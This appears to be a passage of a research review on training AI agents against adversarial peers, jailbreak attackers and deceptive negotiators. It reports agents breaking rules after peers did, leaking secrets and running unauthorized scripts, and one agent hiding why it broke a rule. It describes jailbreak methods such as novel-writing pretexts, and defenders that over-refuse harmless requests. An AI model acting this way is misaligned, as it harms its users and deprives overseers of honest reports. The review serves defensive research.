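Urging the agent directly to open the file backfired, and in reply to one argument it called the rule against doing so "categorical". But when teammates who had promised to obey the rule reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file, the agent usually opened it too, even though nobody had asked it to or given it a reason.

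Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like new information, whereas early encouragement to break a rule is easy to recognise as pressure. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Seeing others break the rule cannot be the whole cause, because violations fell when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, even though they also claimed that several of them had read the file. The earlier promise or the absence of a request could explain the difference. Testing teammates who broke the rule from the start and asked for nothing would help to separate these two explanations.

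The agent's account would not have helped an investigator. It broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had changed the agent's mind, but it never mentioned a teammate as a reason. In about 90% of these cases, it gave no explanation.

@IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* cautions that Check Point tested a single model in one controlled scenario, so the 98% violation rate should not be taken as a general rate. The use of scripted messages from teammates is a less serious limitation, because in a follow-up test, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were just as influential.

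Urging does not always backfire, and a recommendation that an agent would reject on its own may work better when its memory or manager seems to support it. According to Seoul Shinmun's *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026), researchers from New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere tested six recent models on 3,360 workplace tasks. They added up to three bad influences: a peer agent that recommended skipping safety steps, memories of past exceptions to the rules, and a superior who said to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. These figures do not isolate the effect of the peer's advice, and a superior's order carries real authority.

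Agents can also offer a peer something in return for compliance. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping an access token secret. A group of 24 other agents on a forum had the solution, but they demanded that the newcomer hand over the token and run an installation script. In 181 trials, agents gave up the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

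This is closer to a bargain than to Check Point's scenario, because the agent gets help with its task if it complies. GPT-6.1-Sol refused the forum's demands in all 50 of its trials, while most of the leaked tokens came from two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. A supplier's agent might similarly offer a discount if a firm's agent reveals the firm's budget, though the budget might not carry such an explicit warning.

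### What attack training may leave out

AE Studio's test can't show whether attack training produced GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect record, because the models it compared came from different companies and differed in many ways besides attack training. Such training is a possible cause, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. No experiment in this section compares two copies of one model, one trained on generated attacks and one not, so none can show whether such training makes an agent easier or harder to mislead.

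A model that refuses open pressure can still be influenced in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 resisted argument but not lies about a calendar, and Check Point's agent resisted urging but followed its teammates' example. A developer therefore cannot infer from a good score against open pressure that a model will resist deception or the example of other agents.

There is also reason to expect attack training to help more against some attacks than others. Practice on planted instructions, or on blunt commands like Slingshot's, teaches a defender to notice improper requests, but the supplier that quotes a false price makes no such request.

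The training could still help more than this suggests. Some of GPT-Red's attacks rely on false claims, such as the fake administrator label that fooled the vending-machine agent, and a defender might learn from them to check other claims too. It could also do harm by making the defender suspicious of honest partners. A developer could test for both effects with the scheduling task by training one of two identical models on generated attacks, then having both negotiate with honest, persuasive and lying partners. Comparing how the two models dealt with honest partners would show whether the trained one had become better at recognising lies or only less willing to agree to a meeting with anyone.

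## Training against attackers that converse and pursue goals

Attack training mostly lacks long conversations and senders with their own goals. Developers could add both, and work on long conversations is further along.

### Writing in advance or reading the replies

A conversational attacker can write all its messages before the conversation starts and send them whatever the defender answers, or it can read each reply before writing its next message. For example, a purchasing agent might mention at the fifth turn that a rival supplier's $190 quote is binding. A supplier's agent that had already written its twelfth message, claiming that the rival charges $260, would send it anyway, while an agent that read the replies could choose a different lie.

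Attackers that write their messages in advance work surprisingly well against language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft compared SEMA, which writes in advance, with their own attacker, AdvGRPO, which reads the target's replies. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B and trained on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Against GPT-4.1, SEMA succeeded on 92.5% of held-out AdvBench requests and AdvGRPO on 90.0%. On HarmBench's less familiar requests, AdvGRPO succeeded on 91.0% and SEMA on 84.5%. AdvGRPO also led on HarmBench by 9 to 10.5 percentage points against three models it had not trained against.

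Bullwinkel and colleagues think reading replies makes an attacker more flexible with unfamiliar requests. This is plausible, but the two attackers also had different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies. SEMA's strong results fit the earlier finding that a few well-chosen messages account for much of the success of multi-turn jailbreaks.

### Which message earned the reward

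When a conversation succeeds, the training procedure has to decide which messages deserve the credit. AdvGRPO scores each reply separately. A judge model rates from 0 to 10 how closely the reply serves the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attacker's reward for that turn is

reward = a × (c + d) / 200

Ratings of 8, 5 and 7 give 8 × 12 / 200, or 0.48. A message that draws a refusal receives almost no reward here, even if it makes a later success possible. *MJ* (2026), which also credits each turn separately, notes that some messages make immediate progress, while others prepare context that becomes useful only several turns later. The supplier's eleven honest turns would be the second kind. AdvGRPO partly compensates with another reward, based on the judge's rating of the attacker's messages as a series, including the pace of escalation.

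*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead takes two possible replies at the same point, plays each conversation to its end and compares the final rewards. Suppose the purchasing agent can answer the supplier's first question by revealing its budget or by asking for a quote. If the first reply leads to a price of $240 a chair and the second to $200, the second saves $8,000 on 200 chairs. Training would then favour asking for a quote, although the agent agreed to nothing in either reply. Playing out the alternatives takes more computation, and MTSA processed about 20% more tokens than a method that trained only on the last turn.

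The evidence on how to reward a defender is mixed. Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last turn generalises poorly. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShallowDefend* that spreading the reward over every turn made a defender too compliant, and that rewarding the last turn made it safer. The two claims are compatible, because Ma and colleagues spread a single result across the turns without measuring what each turn contributed.

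### AdvGRPO's alternating loop

Bullwinkel and colleagues introduced AdvGRPO in June 2026. Its training runs in stages:

1. The attacker trains alone against a frozen GPT-4.1, first with single messages.
2. To produce a conversational attacker, training continues with conversations of up to three turns. A conversation stops early if a reply scores above 0.9.
3. For joint training, an attacker that has already practised meets an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B as the defender.
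4. The attacker learns for ten steps while the defender is frozen, then the defender learns for ten steps while the attacker is frozen. This repeats for up to 500 steps.

Half of the requests the defender receives are harmful and half are ordinary. On harmful requests, the defender earns 1 minus the attacker's score for the reply, and on ordinary requests it earns a score for relevance and detail.

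The attacker practises first because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Without this head start, the defender soon wins nearly every time and the attacker stops learning. In a test with three runs per version, removing the head start raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks from 21.8% to 32.1%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the runs without the head start varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

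The next table gives the main results for the defender, each from a single training run.

| Test | Before training | Trained against a 7B attacker | Trained against a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attacks that succeeded | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, attacks that succeeded | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, attacks that succeeded | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest, attacks that succeeded | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
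| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

Training against the larger attacker made the defender more resistant, but it also made the defender refuse more harmless requests that looked like attacks. The defender's general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. AdvGame's defender resisted WildJailbreak and DAN better, but answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests.

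None of these results shows how conversational training affects a defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues label every jointly trained defender as single-turn, and all four safety tests consist of single prompts. They built a strong conversational attacker but report no defender that trained against it. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a similar alternating loop, also with single rewritten prompts.

AdvGRPO's attacker also lost most of its variety and came to present almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried rewarding more randomness in its choice of words. This raised a variety score from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The added variety was mostly in the pretext, for example a documentary or a training course instead of a novel. Another method kept the randomness stable and left both variety and success about the same.

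Both remedies act on individual words, but the attacker had narrowed its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrowing explains why DAN's differently styled attacks still worked about a quarter of the time. They chose versions of the defender from when the attacker stopped improving, because further training risked fitting the defender to one narrow style.

### Defenders that trained on conversations

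MTSA trained its defenders in conversations. Its attacker, based on the small open model Zephyr-7B, wrote a plan before each message and had up to five turns. Attacker and defender trained in three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. Training also rewarded the attacker for variety. By the end, the attacker's success rate against a Zephyr defender had fallen from 74.5% to 23.5%.

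*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained defenders on a fixed set of conversations. A planner invents a persona and a strategy, an attacker carries out the strategy, a verifier scores each reply, and an optimiser rewrites messages that lower the score. The system changes its plan in response to the replies, but its models aren't updated between conversations. The team generated 30,000 conversations, replaced the harmful replies with refusals to make the XGuard-Train dataset, and used 14,000 of them for training.

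The next table shows how these defenders and those of Ma and colleagues did against multi-turn attacks not used in their training. ActorAttack and RedQueen hide a harmful goal across several turns. MHJ is a collection of conversations in which people broke earlier defences.

| Training method | Defender | Unfamiliar attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | ActorAttack | 43.5% | 12.5% |
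| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | RedQueen | 57.5% | 19.5% |
| XGuard-Train | Llama-3.1-8B | ActorAttack | 44.0% | 18.9% |
| XGuard-Train | Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 21.4% | 18.2% |
| ShallowDefend | Llama-3.1-8B | MHJ | 62.0% | 41.5% |
| ShallowDefend | Qwen3-8B | MHJ | 77.7% | 24.8% |

Training on attack conversations can help a model resist unfamiliar ones, but the reduction in attack success ranges from almost nothing to more than two thirds. Training Qwen2.5-7B on SafeMTData, an older dataset generated by ActorAttack, cut ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 8.8%, but X-Teaming's only from 79.2% to 77.4%. Training it on XGuard-Train, which X-Teaming generated, cut X-Teaming's rate to 40.9%.

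The attack's success also depends on how many plans and turns the attacker is allowed. Rahman and colleagues report that X-Teaming succeeded 22.6% of the time against the Llama model trained on XGuard-Train, while a heavier version that could try 50 plans and take ten turns succeeded 52.2% of the time.

Ma and colleagues checked MTSA by training it and other methods on the same conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, MTSA lowered the average attack success rate over five tests from 40.1% to 30.8%. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains a model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones, lowered it to 30.6%. On Qwen3-8B, MTSA did somewhat better than the simpler method, with 15.2% against 19.8%, but the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model refused rose from 7.2% to 38.4%. These results suggest that much of MTSA's benefit comes from its training conversations rather than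 its way of assigning credit. They do not refute the original results, because a rival team may not get the best performance from a method.

MTSA reports inconsistent results on over-refusal. Its XSTest score for wrongful refusals improves from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr, but its text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal.

At every turn, the defender in *ShallowDefend* writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the final decision is right for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless. That version produced the results in the table, and it also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless requests from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen.

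This reward would have to change before it could be used to train the purchasing agent. Ma and colleagues know the right decision because they generated each conversation from a harmful or a harmless request. A negotiation is usually legitimate throughout, even if it contains a lie. The best response to the false price would be to ask the rival for a new quote, which is neither complying nor refusing.

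These tests also provide little evidence about attackers that adapt to the finished defender. Ma and colleagues replay scripted conversations and leave adaptive attackers as an open problem. *TRACE* (2026) tests somewhat more broadly, using seven multi-turn attack methods, two of which were not used in the defender's training.

### Attackers that lose their way

An attacker trained only on single prompts may not stay hostile long enough to test a defender. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained Llama-3.1-70B to attack other models. In preliminary 30-turn conversations, the attacker began to abandon its objective after about 15 turns and took on the defender's cooperative tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the defender for its "thoughtful insights".

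Owiredu-Ashley attributes this drift to training on single prompts, in which the attacker never saw a long history of polite replies. The explanation makes sense, but nobody tested it by comparing this attacker with one trained on long conversations. The description of the training data also mentions a generator of multi-turn attacks, which is hard to reconcile with purely single-prompt training.

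A defender that survives 30 turns against such an attacker has resisted only about 15 turns of actual attack. If a developer used these conversations for training, the defender would also earn reward for turns in which the attacker only made small talk.

In the main experiment, the attacker had up to ten turns and was told not to copy the defender's tone. It succeeded in four of 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, three times with its first message. In the other conversations, the defenders tended to refuse more firmly as the conversation continued. This fits the earlier finding that memory can help a defender, but a weakening attacker could produce the same pattern. On three turns, all against Gemini, the attacker refused to write an attack, so Gemini's measured resistance is partly due to the attacker's refusals.

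A friendly tone doesn't prove that an attacker has drifted from its objective. The supplier's agent is pleasant for eleven turns while still trying to make the sale. Researchers could test for drift by replacing the defender late in the conversation with a model that gives in easily. An attacker that still has its objective should take the opportunity to pursue it.

### Hostile members of a team

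Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, bring training closer to a world of many agents. Their defenders work in teams of three and train on mathematics problems while attackers rewrite jailbreaks to use against them. The attackers first study about 4,000 examples, then both sides learn together. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the rewards are

defender's reward = α × safety + β × task

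attacker's reward = −α × safety

Safety is 1 if the output is safe and −1 if not, and task is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if not. In the first half of training, the safety weight α is 1 and the task weight β is 0.5, so a safe but wrong answer earns 0.5 and a correct but unsafe one earns −0.5. In the second half, the weights swap to emphasise the task, which reverses these two scores. A defender does best throughout by being both safe and correct, but in the second half it loses more for a wrong answer than for an unsafe one.

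The table compares teams of three Qwen2.5-7B agents before and after training. All agents in a team could message each other. An attack succeeded if the team's final output was harmful, and the last column shows the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point.

| Attack | Attacks that succeeded | Agents that behaved unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives a malicious personality | 33.7% → 0% | 43.1% → 2.6% |
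| Jailbreaks inserted into messages between agents, mathematics tasks | 33.3% → 3.3% | 67.8% → 45.2% |
| Jailbreaks inserted into the user's instructions, coding tasks | 34.9% → 14.9% | 60.9% → 40.5% |

The teams became much safer, and the 7B agents also got slightly better at their tasks. But many individual agents still misbehaved before the team produced a safe answer. Pan and colleagues describe keeping the share of misbehaving agents below 35% as a goal, but it reached 50% in their results for the smaller 3B agents. If one of those agents could make payments, it could do harm even when the team's final answer was safe.

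When one agent had a malicious personality, training against attackers that kept learning lowered attack success by 12% more than training against a fixed set of attacks did. In the other two scenarios, the benefit was marginal. Pan and colleagues report that attacks became more varied during training, which would be an exception to the usual narrowing. However, they measured how far the attacks had moved from the starting examples, so an attacker that settled on a single new trick would also score well.

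The goal of these attackers is still to elicit a harmful output, not to get a good result for themselves. The agents in a team share a task, so none has to bargain with another. A defender trained this way gets practice with hostile messages from peers, but not with a supplier who prefers an honest sale to no sale.

### Learning when to be persuaded

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) address another part of the problem, that a peer may be right. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. The models wrote several replies at each turn, which produced a tree of possible conversations. Some replies argued from logic, emotion or credibility, and others were written under instructions to accept or resist the argument.

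Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of every reply that followed from it:

score(reply) = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of the replies directly below it

A wrong or incomplete reply could score well if it led to correct answers later. Training then taught models to prefer higher-scoring replies. One version used only examples of resisting a wrong answer, another used only examples of accepting a right one, and the balanced version used both equally. The results for Llama-3.1-70B are averages over three runs.

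| Version | Kept a right answer under pressure | Switched from a wrong answer to a right one | Average of the two | Adopted misinformation in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 85.8% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 22.7% |

A developer who looked only at misinformation would choose the version trained to resist, although it almost never accepted a correction. In some runs it learned to refuse to answer at all, which helps explain why it did not keep right answers more often. The harm from misplaced distrust is clearer with Llama-3.1-8B. Training it only to resist doubled the rate at which it kept right answers, from 27.1% to 54.7%, but cut the rate at which it accepted right answers offered to it from 59.2% to 19.4%. With balanced training,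 these rates were 61.7% and 60.2%, respectively.

Balanced training also improved how well models worked together. Before training, when Llama-3.1-70B discussed questions with the weaker 8B model, the weaker model often lowered the stronger one's accuracy. Training raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and made it matter much less which model spoke first.

The main limitation for a negotiation is how the model decides whom to believe. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the balanced 8B model switched answers when it considered the other model's answer more probable than its own, and that how confident the other model sounded made no significant difference. This works well for trivia, where the model has often seen the right answer during its original training. It is much less useful for a rival's current price, because the purchasing agent can't know that from its training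 and $260 is a plausible price for a chair.

The persuaders also had no stake in the outcome. They argued because they were prompted to, and nothing taught them which lies work. Rewarding a buyer and a seller for the price each gets would give both a stake, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that a buyer trained to get a good price became no more sceptical. A defender probably needs to practise against a sender that benefits from lying, in a setting where the defender can check claims and sometimes benefits from doing so.

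### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out which feature of training matters, a developer could make four copies of one base model and train them differently:

| Copy | Opponents in training | What earns the opponent a reward |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | Honest suppliers only | Nothing, since they don't learn |
| Single attacks | Honest suppliers, and attackers that insert one message | Making the buyer break a rule |
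| Conversing attackers | Honest suppliers, and attackers that read each reply | Making the buyer break a rule |
| Goal-pursuing peers | Honest suppliers, and suppliers free to lie | The profit on a completed sale |

All four copies should get the same amount of training and the same rewards for serving their user. Every copy needs practice with honest suppliers, or the last one might win only because it had learned to bargain. Profit should depend on a completed sale, so that the peers do not learn to wreck negotiations.

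The simulation would record the rival's true price. When the supplier says that the rival now charges $260, this should be true half the time. If the buyer cannot check, true and false claims look identical, so training can only make it believe both more often or both less often. The buyer therefore needs a way to ask the rival for a new quote, though this would take some time.

After training, each copy would negotiate with peers built on unfamiliar models and with unfamiliar goals, such as getting a refund or a convenient meeting time. Some peers should also train against each finished copy, all with the same budget, because the Go experiments showed how much a fixed set of opponents can flatter a defender. The developer would measure three things:

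- harmful concessions, where the buyer accepts terms worse than its best alternative
- fair deals, as a share of the negotiations where one was possible
- true information accepted, as a share of the true claims that should have changed the buyer's decision

If the copy trained on single attacks did as well as the one trained against goal-pursuing peers, existing methods would be enough for these negotiations. If the copy trained on conversing attackers matched the goal-pursuing copy and both beat the single-attack copy, the improvement would come from including conversation in training. If only the copy trained against goal-pursuing peers did better, that would suggest the improvement came from the sender having a goal.

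About 900 negotiations per copy would normally be enough to detect a fall in harmful concessions from 20% to 15%. The developer should also repeat the training itself several times, because AdvGRPO's results varied widely between runs.

A fall in harmful concessions would not be enough to show that a copy had improved. The following numbers are invented, for 1,000 negotiations each:

| Invented result | Deals | Harmful concessions | Fair deals | True information accepted |
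|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 800 | 160 | 640 | 80% |
| Trained, but only less willing to deal | 400 | 80 | 320 | 40% |
| Trained, and better at recognising lies | 720 | 80 | 640 | 80% |

Both trained copies make half as many harmful concessions as the untrained one. The reluctant copy does so only because it makes half as many deals, and the share of its deals that are harmful is still 20%. The copy that recognises lies keeps all 640 fair deals, and only 11% of its deals are harmful.

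Suppose every fair office-chair deal gains the firm $2,000 and every harmful one loses it $8,000. The untrained copy gains and loses $1.28 million, and the reluctant copy gains and loses $640,000, so both break even. The copy that recognises lies earns $640,000 overall. If a harmful deal cost $12,000 instead, the untrained copy would lose $640,000 overall and the reluctant copy $320,000, but the firm could avoid any loss by not letting the agent buy chairs.
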